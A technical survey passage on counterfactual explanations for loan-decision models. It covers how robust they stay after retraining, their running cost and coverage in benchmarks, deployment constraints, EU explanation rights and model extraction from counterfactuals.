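A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of a single value for each. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, use it to limit how much confidence a counterfactual can lose. Their method, PSCE, follows gradients to a point that gets the desired decision with an average probability of at least 1 − δ and a low variance across the posterior. They prove that after an update the probability is at least

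1 − δ − 2·√(KL/2)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new posterior is from the old one and is zero when they are equal. With δ = 0.05, the probability stays above one half if KL is at most 0.101.

The factor of 2 makes the limit on KL stricter than necessary. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same event. That distance is at most √(KL/2), so dropping the factor would raise the permitted KL to 0.405.

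The experiments covered very small updates. Duell and Fan trained a network on 95% of a breast cancer dataset and added the rest 1% at a time, changing only the final layer at a very low learning rate. The probability for the example counterfactual never fell below 0.997, and the bound was always at least 0.968. But the largest KL was 0.0005, about 200 times smaller than the formula's limit. They found that larger learning rates make the bound too loose to be useful, so the bound is of little use to a bank that retrains from scratch.

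The bank cannot know the KL divergence until it has updated the model, and by then a single query per counterfactual shows whether the old advice still works. The bound is more useful for setting a limit in advance, so that the bank rejects any update that moves the posterior too far. The bank could also protect old advice by changing how the model is trained. Jiang and colleagues describe work by Ferrario and Loi, who added counterfactuals to the training data. This made the counterfactuals more likely to stay valid after later shifts in the data, though it can unbalance the training set because the added cases are not real observations. It also doesn't help a bank whose supplier trains the model.

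### Retraining many models and querying them

The bank can retrain the model many times, for example on random samples of its records, and see which points most of the new models approve, instead of guessing how far the weights could move. Suppose five retrained models give the following results.

| Retrained formula | Score at income 32, debt 6 | Score at income 32.3, debt 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09·income − 0.20·debt − 1.8 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
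| 0.10·income − 0.20·debt − 2.1 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.11·income − 0.20·debt − 2.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 0.10·income − 0.21·debt − 1.9 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.10·income − 0.19·debt − 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Three of the five models approve the original counterfactual, and all five approve a point 15% farther along the same route. All five are within the 10% limit, but covering every model within that limit required a 60% longer route, because in one of them every number shifts against the applicant at once. Retraining may rarely produce such a model.

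Five approvals are weak evidence, however. BetaRCE, a 2025 method by Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, turns the count into a probability. Its user picks a share δ and a confidence level α. The program accepts a counterfactual only if, with confidence α, at least a share δ of all the models that retraining could produce would approve it. The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes what a count of approvals and refusals reveals about an unknown share. If every share is equally likely at the start and all n retrained models approve, the confidence that the share exceeds 0.9 is

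1 − 0.9^(n+1)

For five models this is only 47%. It takes 28 unanimous models to reach 95%, or 45 if one of them refuses.

BetaRCE starts from a counterfactual that another explainer, such as growing spheres, has found and moves it until it passes the test. It reads no weights or gradients, so it works with any type of model. But it has to query the whole set of retrained models for every candidate, as Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) point out in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*. With 28 models and 300 candidates, that is 8,400 queries for one applicant.

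The larger obstacle is that retraining requires the training records and procedure, which neither an applicant nor a bank that rents its model has. Queries to the current model can't replace them. Two suppliers could sell models that currently give identical answers to every query, though one supplier retrains its model every month and the other never does. A query-only explainer would return the same counterfactuals for both models, but retraining could invalidate only the first supplier's.

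### Leaving a margin without retraining

Someone who can query only the current model can still require a counterfactual to score above the minimum for approval. If the explainer looks for a score of 0.2 instead of 0, the loan applicant's nearest counterfactual becomes an income of 32.4 and a debt of 5.2. This is 20% farther away, but the retrained formula approves it with a score of 0.08. Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that a high score alone may not be enough for complex models. RobX, which Dutta and colleagues introduced for tree ensembles in 2022, therefore also queries random points around the counterfactual and requires their scores to be high on average and vary little.

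In a random forest, the share of trees that approve a point helps predict whether the point will still be approved after retraining. Each tree learns from its own random sample of the data, so the current votes are a sample of how new trees trained on the same records would vote. If 51 of 100 trees approve a point, a new forest of 100 trees approves it with a probability of only about 53%. With 60 votes the probability is about 91%, and with 70 it is above 99%. These figures again assume that every share was equally likely before the votes were counted. Forel and colleagues use an integer program to find points with more than a bare majority of votes, and Jiang and colleagues classify the method's guarantee as probabilistic. The method needs the structure of the trees, but a query-only search could apply the same higher threshold if the forest returns its share of votes.

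The calculation doesn't carry over to boosted trees such as those in XGBoost, because each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. It also assumes that the training records stay the same. If the bank retrains on new customers, the trees may vote differently for reasons that can't be seen in the old forest's votes.

### The price in distance

Kostrzewa and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own, CROCE. With CROCE, the bank does the preparation once, in advance. It retrains its model 40 times on random samples of the training data and records, for each known example, the average probability that the 40 models give to the desired class. It then trains a normalizing flow, a neural network that can calculate how common an input is in the data, and does so separately for each level of agreement among the models.

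For a new applicant, the program follows the flow's gradients to a nearby point that is sufficiently common among inputs with an average probability of at least γ. The user can change γ without retraining anything. γ sets a minimum for the average probability, not for the share of models that approve. If all 40 models give an input a probability of 0.7, the average is 0.7, but all 40 approve it.

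The test used a neural network and a logistic regression (a linear model) on each of three datasets. Kostrzewa and colleagues trained 30 new models on records that the original model had never seen, and measured how many of them gave each counterfactual the intended prediction. The table shows the results on HELOC, the credit dataset that earlier benchmarks call FICO. Distances are sums of changes on features scaled from 0 to 1.

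| Method | Neural network: distance | Neural network: new models that accept | Linear model: distance | Linear model: new models that accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF (realistic counterfactuals, no protection) | 1.79 | 65% | 1.80 | 42% |
| RobX, default | 1.39 | 79% | 1.30 | 43% |
| BetaRCE | 1.86 | 79% | 2.70 | 90% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 2.20 | 93% | 3.38 | 99.9% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.8 | 2.56 | 97% | 4.41 | 100% |
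| RobX, strict | 3.35 | 97% | 4.68 | 99.6% |

When counterfactuals had no protection against model changes, more than half of the new linear models rejected people who had made the changes the original model required. PPCEF's counterfactuals were valid for the original model in 99.6% of cases, so checking validity on that model alone did not reveal this problem.

Kostrzewa and colleagues set BetaRCE to δ = 0.9, but its counterfactuals remained valid for only 79% of new neural networks trained on entirely different records. The figure was 93% when the new models were trained on the original records plus some new ones. BetaRCE probably did worse in the first test because its guarantee applies to the kind of retraining that the user simulated, and switching to entirely different records is a bigger change. CROCE, which has no formal guarantee, had the same problem to a lesser degree.

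CROCE's counterfactuals remain valid more often partly because they are farther from the original input. At γ = 0.7, its counterfactuals for the linear model were 25% farther away than BetaRCE's and almost twice as far as PPCEF's. But for the neural network, CROCE's counterfactuals needed a distance of 2.56 to remain valid for 97% of the new models, while those from the strict version of RobX needed 3.35. An applicant who can act within a month might still prefer a closer counterfactual, since the bank is less likely to have retrained its model by then.

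### When the new model is of a different kind

A bank may also replace its model with a different type that is about as accurate. Researchers call the existence of many such models "model multiplicity". In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of classifier on each dataset, including a nearest-neighbour model, a random forest, two kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks. They measured the average share of the seven that accepted a counterfactual.

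Their method, DensityFlow, rests on the idea that different models tend to agree where data are plentiful and to disagree where they are rare. To measure how plentiful the data are, the program adds uniformly random points to the training data and trains a surrogate network to tell apart the ordinary classes and this "noise" class. For the best possible surrogate, the difference between the raw scores for "approve" and "noise" is

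log p(x | approve) + a constant

where p is the density of approved applicants around x. The random points are equally dense everywhere, so only the density of real approved applicants can change the difference. A second network learns to move refused applicants along a smooth path to a point with a high density and the desired decision, while keeping the path short.

The program first queries the seven models at this stage, when it sends them the points it generates. It uses their outputs to correct the surrogate and adjusts the second network. It makes no queries in regions that its counterfactuals never reach.

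| Dataset | DensityFlow: models that accept | DensityFlow: distance | BetaRCE: models that accept | BetaRCE: distance | Argumentative ensembling: models that accept | Argumentative ensembling: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90% | 1.60 | 75% | 2.61 | 66% | 1.92 |
| COMPAS | 73% | 1.18 | 59% | 1.41 | 61% | 1.54 |
| HELOC | 76% | 1.81 | 77% | 1.64 | 66% | 3.09 |
| Blood | 66% | 1.53 | 29% | 1.57 | 51% | 1.55 |

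Argumentative ensembling selects from existing counterfactuals, one for each model, rather than generating its own. The comparison also disadvantages BetaRCE, which Stępka and colleagues designed for mild changes to one model. Here it received the seven classifiers as its set of retrained models, but it still performed slightly better on HELOC.

Tan and colleagues counted the queries each method made during training or search on two datasets, Adult and an artificial one made of spirals. DensityFlow made fewer than BetaRCE and argumentative ensembling on both. The count excludes queries made when producing the final explanations, and Tan and colleagues caution that the methods work too differently for it to settle which is better. DensityFlow was not always faster, though. On HELOC, the whole process took 734 seconds, compared with 427 for BetaRCE and 648 for argumentative ensembling.

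Most of the benefit seems to come from the data. Without the queries to the seven models, DensityFlow's result on Adult fell from 90% to 77%, which was still above BetaRCE's. This is useful for someone who has records but little access to the models. However, the link between how rare a case is and how much the models disagree on it is fairly weak, with a rank correlation of 0.19 to 0.24 on the four datasets. The seven models disagreed 1.6 to 2 times as much in the sparsest fifth of cases as in the densest fifth.

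Moving people towards common profiles can also produce advice that no one can follow. In an example from the Adult dataset, a 19-year-old unmarried woman who works 12 hours a week becomes a married 30-year-old with a degree and a federal job. Tan and colleagues consider this direction reasonable. In a test where half of the people were women, only 43% of the counterfactuals were, so the program changed at least 7% of the people from women to men. Most high earners in the data are men, so male profiles form the denser region. A bank would have to hold features like sex and age constant before using such advice, which would leave fewer ways to reach a region where the models agree.

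### One counterfactual for several models in use together

Some lenders run several models at once, so a single counterfactual may have to satisfy more than one of them. If the lender takes a majority vote, the combined models act as one classifier, which any query-only explainer can treat as a black box. Finding a counterfactual is harder when every model must approve the loan, or when the applicant doesn't know which lender's model will be used.

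*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) gives an example in which three classifiers all refuse someone who wants to borrow more than £10,000 for less than ten years. Borrowing less changes only one classifier's decision, while taking a longer term changes all three. Each option changes one feature, so an ordinary distance measure can't separate them, although the longer term is clearly better advice. The paper defines counterfactuals that must change the decisions of all the models, some of them, or at least a given number of groups of models.

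When no nearby point satisfies every model, the explainer has to decide how much weight to give the strictest one. Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, make this adjustable. They define each model's loss as 1 minus its approval probability and combine the losses into

(1/θ) · log(average of e^(θ·loss))

Suppose three models give a candidate approval probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, so their losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The formula gives about 0.33, the average loss, when θ is close to 0, and 0.59 when θ is 10. As θ grows, the result approaches the largest loss, 0.7. The program starts from an ordinary counterfactual for one randomly chosen model and follows the gradient of this formula until the combined loss falls below a limit τ. It needs the gradients of all the models, although a search that can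 only query the models could use the same formula with their scores.

Noorani and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals still hold after the model changes, using sets of 20 neural networks, each trained with a different random selection of records left out. On German Credit, counterfactuals generated without a limit on the combined loss produced the desired outcome on 59% of the networks, at a distance of 1.13 from the original input. The table shows how the distance grew as they tightened the limit at θ = 10.

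| Limit on the combined loss (τ) | Distance | Networks that accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no effective limit) | 1.13 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 77% |
| 0.7 | 3.03 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 3.39 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 3.46 | 100% |

A counterfactual that satisfied every network was three times as far from the input as the original one. On HELOC, the same method raised acceptance from 75% to 97% and increased the distance from 0.88 to 1.49. These networks already exist, unlike a future retrained model, so the lender can confirm the final counterfactual by querying each one once.

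## Running cost, coverage and fit with real systems

A bank that refuses thousands of applicants a day needs an explainer that runs quickly, finds a counterfactual for nearly all of them and works with the bank's model as deployed. Several research groups have measured speed and coverage, but their results depend heavily on which models they explained and whose software they ran.

### The CEL benchmark

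CEL, the library by Furman and colleagues, contains 14 methods. Ten explain one case at a time, two search for changes that would help everyone with an unwanted decision, and two search for changes that would help a group. Furman and colleagues tested them on 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for regression. For each dataset, they trained a simple linear model and a small neural network using five-fold cross-validation and explained cases from the held-out fifth each time.

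The article compares seven of the single-case methods on classification. CCHVAE, which generates counterfactuals with an autoencoder, was the fastest, averaging 11.7 seconds, followed by CADEX. CEGP was the slowest, at 474.4 seconds. The article's conclusion gives a range from under one second for Wachter's method to over 470 for CEGP. However, Wachter's method was not among those seven, and it averaged 7.4 seconds on the regression datasets, so the lowest figure probably comes from other runs.

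The main article also doesn't specify whether a time covers one explanation or a batch of test cases. For a bank that refuses 10,000 applicants a day, explaining one day's refusals with CEGP would take 55 days of computing if the reported 474 seconds covers one applicant, or 13 hours if it covers a batch of 100.

The numeric datasets allowed a direct comparison of gradient-based and query-based search. The task was to find an input that raised the predicted value by 20% of its range. Wachter's method, which follows the gradient, took 7.4 seconds. CEARM, which uses Bayesian optimisation as ACE does, took 69.5 seconds. Furman and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable, since both missed the target by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the requested rise was 0.2, so returning the original input unchanged would only have doubled the error.

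Bayesian optimisation uses a lot of computing time to choose each query, which is worthwhile when queries are slow or expensive. Small networks return predictions almost instantly, so the extra computation saved no time here. CEARM might have done better in a benchmark that counted queries instead of seconds.

Every model in the benchmark had usable gradients, so the comparison can't show the main advantage of query-only methods. CEARM would also run on a random forest, unlike the gradient version of Wachter's method.

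Explaining many people at once can reduce the computation needed per person. In the loan example, the advice "earn £2,000 more and repay £4,000" raises every score by 1, so it works only for applicants who scored at least −1. Advice with a fixed direction but a variable size can reach more people. The benchmark results fit this pattern. AReS, which looks for one fixed change, worked for only 17% of people on the Adult census data, while GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, which vary the size, worked for nearly everyone. GLANCE also did well when it explained smaller groups, but it moved some people into regions where real cases are rare. T-CREx, the other group method, seldom found advice, but the advice it did find was more realistic and closer to people's original circumstances.

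### Why speed rankings disagree

In Guidotti's benchmark, simple searches such as growing spheres were generally faster than the library programs. Two other papers also timed growing spheres, DiCE and Wachter's method. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) presented a software library with a benchmark of 11 methods, and *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2022) compared four programs on several kinds of model. The table shows the range of average times in seconds per explanation.

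| Program | Pawelczyk and colleagues | Moreira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Growing spheres | 0.01 | 0.13 to 4.45 |
| DiCE | 0.13 to 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.20 |
| Wachter's method | 0.01 to 15.72 | 1.84 to 63.71 |

Growing spheres was more than ten times as fast as DiCE in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, but DiCE was faster in all six cases where Moreira and colleagues ran both. The two groups probably ran different DiCE algorithms. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe theirs as a gradient search. Moreira and colleagues also explained trees and forests, where a gradient search can't work, so they must have used one of DiCE's query-only modes at least for those.

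In a benchmark by Pawelczyk and colleagues, Wachter's method took an average of 0.02 seconds on a neural network trained on credit data and 15.72 seconds on one trained on the Adult data, where half the searches failed. A successful search can stop early, but a failing one usually continues until it reaches a limit. If the successful searches on Adult took a small fraction of a second, the failed ones must have averaged about 31 seconds, and the overall average would mostly reflect the limit that a programmer chose.

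How a program groups its queries can affect its running time more than how many it makes. Suppose each call to a model takes one millisecond, plus a thousandth of a millisecond for each input in it. Sending 10,000 inputs one at a time takes ten seconds, while sending them together takes 11 milliseconds. Growing spheres can send a whole layer of random points in one call, so the 45 rounds of 10,000 points in the earlier example, 450,000 queries in all, would take half a second. A gradient search needs the result of each step before it can take the next, so 1,000 steps for one applicant take at least a second.

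Default settings also affect the rankings. Guidotti ran every tool with the settings that its library or paper suggested. For growing spheres, the cautious settings that Laugel and colleagues used take about 1,500 times as many queries as the 302 in the loan example, so the method could rank near the top or the bottom of a benchmark depending on the settings.

Training time can also distort speed comparisons. Seldon, which develops ALIBI, says CEGP's prototypes, which are averages of typical cases from each class, speed up the search. Yet CEGP was the slowest program both in CEL and for Moreira and colleagues, who measured times between 22 and 291 seconds. They suspect that their version trained a new autoencoder for every explanation. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that when a method trains its autoencoder only once, the average computation per explanation falls as the number of explanations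 grows.

### Trees, forests and neural networks

Moreira and colleagues tested whether the type of model affects the explanations. They trained a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network on each of five datasets, with similar accuracy. They then explained 20 test inputs per model, running each program five times per input, and concluded that the type of model has no significant impact on how programs generate counterfactuals.

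Their own measurements suggest otherwise. The table shows averages for the breast cancer data, which has 30 features.

| | Decision tree | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing spheres: features changed | 1.73 | 7.36 | 12.06 |
| Growing spheres: seconds | 0.13 | 0.63 | 4.45 |
| DiCE: seconds | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Wachter's method: seconds | 2.05 | 63.71 | 16.76 |
| CEGP: seconds | 24.72 | 254.70 | 81.60 |

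An explanation that changes two measurements is far easier to use than one that changes 12. Across the five datasets, CEGP took 8 to 11 times as long on a forest as on a single tree, probably because each query has to pass through every tree. Moreira and colleagues write that decision trees gave the best counterfactuals, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

The evidence for "no impact" comes mainly from Wachter's method and CEGP, and it looks doubtful. On the breast cancer data, Wachter's method found counterfactuals for 75% of inputs on each of the three models, at an average distance of 24.84 every time. CEGP's figures were also identical across the models, but three separately trained models should not have decision boundaries in exactly the same places. Wachter's method changed all 30 features by similar amounts, about 0.83 each on the rescaled data, so the search may have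 jumped to the edge of the permitted range without locating the boundary. If so, the identical results would show that these programs behaved badly on all three models.

Coverage differed more between explainers than between models. DiCE and growing spheres found a counterfactual for every input, though Moreira and colleagues ran growing spheres only on the two datasets without categorical features. CEGP found one for 10% to 60% of inputs.

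### When a search finds nothing

Coverage depends on what counts as success. Suppose the bank approves applicants with a score of at least 0, sends those between −0.5 and 0 to a member of staff, and refuses the rest. For the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, the nearest input with a different decision is now an income of 31 and a debt of 8, which would only send the case to a member of staff. A benchmark that accepts any change of decision would count this as a success, even though it would not secure the loan the applicant wanted.

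In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues measured how much this matters for images. They used five programs to try to change images into every other class. The tests covered nine neural networks, a dataset of handwritten digits and a dataset of small photographs. The table compares the share of all requested changes that succeeded with the share of images for which at least one change succeeded.

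| Program | Digits: all changes | Digits: at least one | Photographs: all changes | Photographs: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 75% | 99% |
| ALIBI's version of Wachter's method | 61% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| CEGP | 67% | 100% | 66% | 100% |

PIECE changes the features of an image that are unusual for the target class. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Excluding searches that ran out of time raises the rates to 78% and 17%, so more time would not have fixed every failure. Kareem and colleagues also blame overly restrictive search settings and bugs in the published code. A lender with several risk grades should therefore test an explainer on each change of grade that its customers want.

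A method can also reach full coverage by giving advice that people cannot act on. On the Adult data, where Pawelczyk and colleagues treated age, sex and race as fixed, Wachter's method changed an average of 0.83 of these features per counterfactual for the neural network and 0.94 for a linear model. The version they ran cannot hold a feature constant. Growing spheres can, and it changed about 0.1 on average while finding a counterfactual for everyone.

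If an exhaustive search such as an integer program finds no counterfactual, none exists among the permitted changes, so a bank can check whether its list of those changes is too short. A failed random search doesn't show whether a counterfactual exists. The integer program of Ustun and colleagues found a permitted change that would help only 52% of the people refused by the linear model for the Adult data. The list of permitted changes was probably too short, because growing spheres found counterfactuals for all of the other 48% and rarely changed a fixed feature.

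### A day's queries

Suppose the bank's explainer may use 1,000 queries per explanation, the bank explains 10,000 refusals a day, and each query takes 5 milliseconds. The resulting ten million queries take 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. One machine could do it overnight, but if applicants expect an answer during a ten-hour working day, the bank needs two machines.

The table applies the same assumptions to methods whose query counts appeared earlier. It leaves out the time each program spends on its own calculations.

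| Method | Queries per explanation | Computing per day |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained in advance | 2 | 2 minutes |
| ACE | about 65 | 54 minutes |
| NICE with 12 features | at most 78 | 65 minutes |
| DiCE's random mode, with the limit Tabei used | 10,000 | 6 days |
| Genetic search | about 100,000 | 58 days |
| Growing spheres with very thin layers | 450,000 | 260 days |

The generator by Samoilescu and colleagues also needs about 12.8 million training queries, or 18 hours of computing, each time the bank replaces its model. This would be a small burden for a bank that retrains once a month. With daily retraining, the generator would need more queries than an explainer that uses 1,000 per applicant.

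These figures assume that the model handles one query at a time. If it accepts 100 inputs in a 5-millisecond call, the 14 hours fall to about eight minutes, as long as the explainer can prepare 100 queries at once. Batching doesn't lower the bill when a supplier charges for each input. At a tenth of a penny per query, an explainer that makes 1,000 queries per explanation would cost £10,000 a day, and ACE would cost £650.

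Access to gradients reduces computing time for large inputs. Computing a neural network's gradient typically takes about as long as two or three queries, regardless of the number of features. Estimating the gradient instead takes 206 queries for the 103 columns of the Adult data. In the time needed for 1,000 queries, an explainer with access to gradients can take more than 300 steps, while one that estimates them can take four.

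### Who can run what

The owner of a neural network has the widest choice, because both gradient searches and query-only programs will run on it. Software is often the main obstacle. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that many published programs work only with models from one machine learning library, and that many have little documentation beyond the commands that reproduce a paper's results. Converting a model can also cause failures. When Kareem and colleagues converted a network for use in two libraries, ALIBI's version of Wachter's method failed on almost every image, although it worked on the networks they had trained separately. None of the usual searches is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual for a neural network.

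Exact integer programs such as OCEAN work on tree ensembles, but gradient searches don't, because they need a differentiable model. DiCE's documentation recommends its query-only modes for scikit-learn models, which include random forests. Those modes are easier to set up than an integer program, but they can't prove that no closer counterfactual exists. Neither approach guarantees that a counterfactual will still be valid after the model is retrained.

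Many companies deploy a model inside a larger service that cleans the data, applies the model and enforces business rules. Suppose the bank rounds each income down to a multiple of £5,000 before computing the score. An explainer that reads only the formula recommends an income of 32 and a debt of 6. The service rounds the income to 30, gets a score of −0.2 and refuses the loan. A query-only explainer can treat the whole service as the model b, and would find that the nearest approved application keeps the income of 30 and cuts the debt to 5.

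The DiCE tutorial *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* demonstrates this kind of use with scikit-learn pipelines, which join data preparation and a model. Samoilescu and colleagues make a similar point about their generator. Because it learns only from the model's outputs, the program can round an age of 40.3 to 40 or choose a single marital status before each query, although neither operation has a useful gradient. But a query-only explainer can't vary anything that the service looks up itself. If a bank fetches a credit rating from another company, the explainer can change the income on the form but not the rating.

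An auditor with access to a scoring service can run growing spheres, ACE, genetic searches and DiCE's random mode. NICE and FACE also need records of real people, which the auditor may not have. The format of the scores can also affect which methods work. Suppose the service rounds the probability of approval, 1/(1 + e^−z), to two decimals and returns 0.27 for an applicant. Raising or lowering the applicant's income by £10 leaves the result at 0.27, so the estimated slope is zero. Raising it by £1,000 gives 0.29 and lowering it by the same amount gives 0.25, so the estimated slope is 0.02 per £1,000, close to the true value of 0.0197. The auditor can report the counterfactuals a search finds, but can't conclude from a failed search that an applicant has no way to get approved.

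An applicant who sees only the decision has the fewest options. Some lenders offer an online eligibility checker, which the applicant can use to search by hand. The checker approves an income of 60 with the old debt, and five more tries, each halfway between a refusal and an approval, locate the income threshold of 40 to within £940. Six more tries that vary the debt locate its threshold of 5 to within about £310. These twelve tries give two usable options, but not the shorter combined change to (32, 6). Without a checker, each query is a real application that may take days, and entering false figures in one could be a crime, so the applicant has to ask the bank for an explanation.

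### The right to an explanation

European law gives some support to people affected by automated credit assessments. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had found the customer's credit insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on case C-203/22, the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, clear enough for the customer to understand and challenge it. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a summary from a banking-law centre, adds that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not hand over the algorithm. Even if the company claims trade secrecy, it must give information to a court or authority, which then weighs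 the interests on both sides. A counterfactual can help someone challenge a decision by showing how different data would have changed the result, provided that it is valid for the model that made the decision.

### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

Counterfactuals reveal where a model's boundaries lie, so companies have a reason to worry about trade secrets. In the forest of three stumps, the loan applicant's nearest counterfactual was an income of 35 and a debt of 9, and that one answer reveals two of the forest's three thresholds exactly.

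In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) reconstructed decision trees and random forests using only the decisions and exact nearest counterfactuals returned by a service. The copies were guaranteed to give the same decision as the original for every possible input, although their internal structure could differ. The method needed far fewer queries than earlier attacks. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, because large forests often contain redundant trees and a much smaller model can reproduce their decisions.

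The guarantee of a perfect copy depends on exact counterfactuals, but an attacker may still be able to make a good copy from approximate ones. If the bank suggested an income of 36.2 and a debt of 7.5, the applicant would learn only that the thresholds lie somewhere between the old figures and the new ones. However, Khouna and colleagues also tested older attacks, which train a surrogate model on the answers they collect and accept an imperfect copy. These attacks produced better copies from DiCE's approximate counterfactuals than from OCEAN's exact ones. Khouna and colleagues think this is because DiCE's answers are more varied and don't all lie next to a boundary, so they give the surrogate more information about the rest of the model.

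How many queries a company allows matters at least as much. Someone who can query the forest freely can find the same thresholds by binary search, without any counterfactuals. A query-only explainer can't reveal anything that unlimited queries would not, because its explanations are themselves built from queries. An exact explainer with access to the trees may save someone copying the model many queries.

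The reconstruction also required a service that would explain any invented input and search for a counterfactual within a chosen region. A bank that explains only its decisions on real applications, and only to the person concerned, reveals much less, although many applicants could still pool their explanations. A company that sells explanations as an online service can't easily set the same limits. Khouna and colleagues suggest that future research study whether privacy protections for counterfactuals would weaken such attacks.
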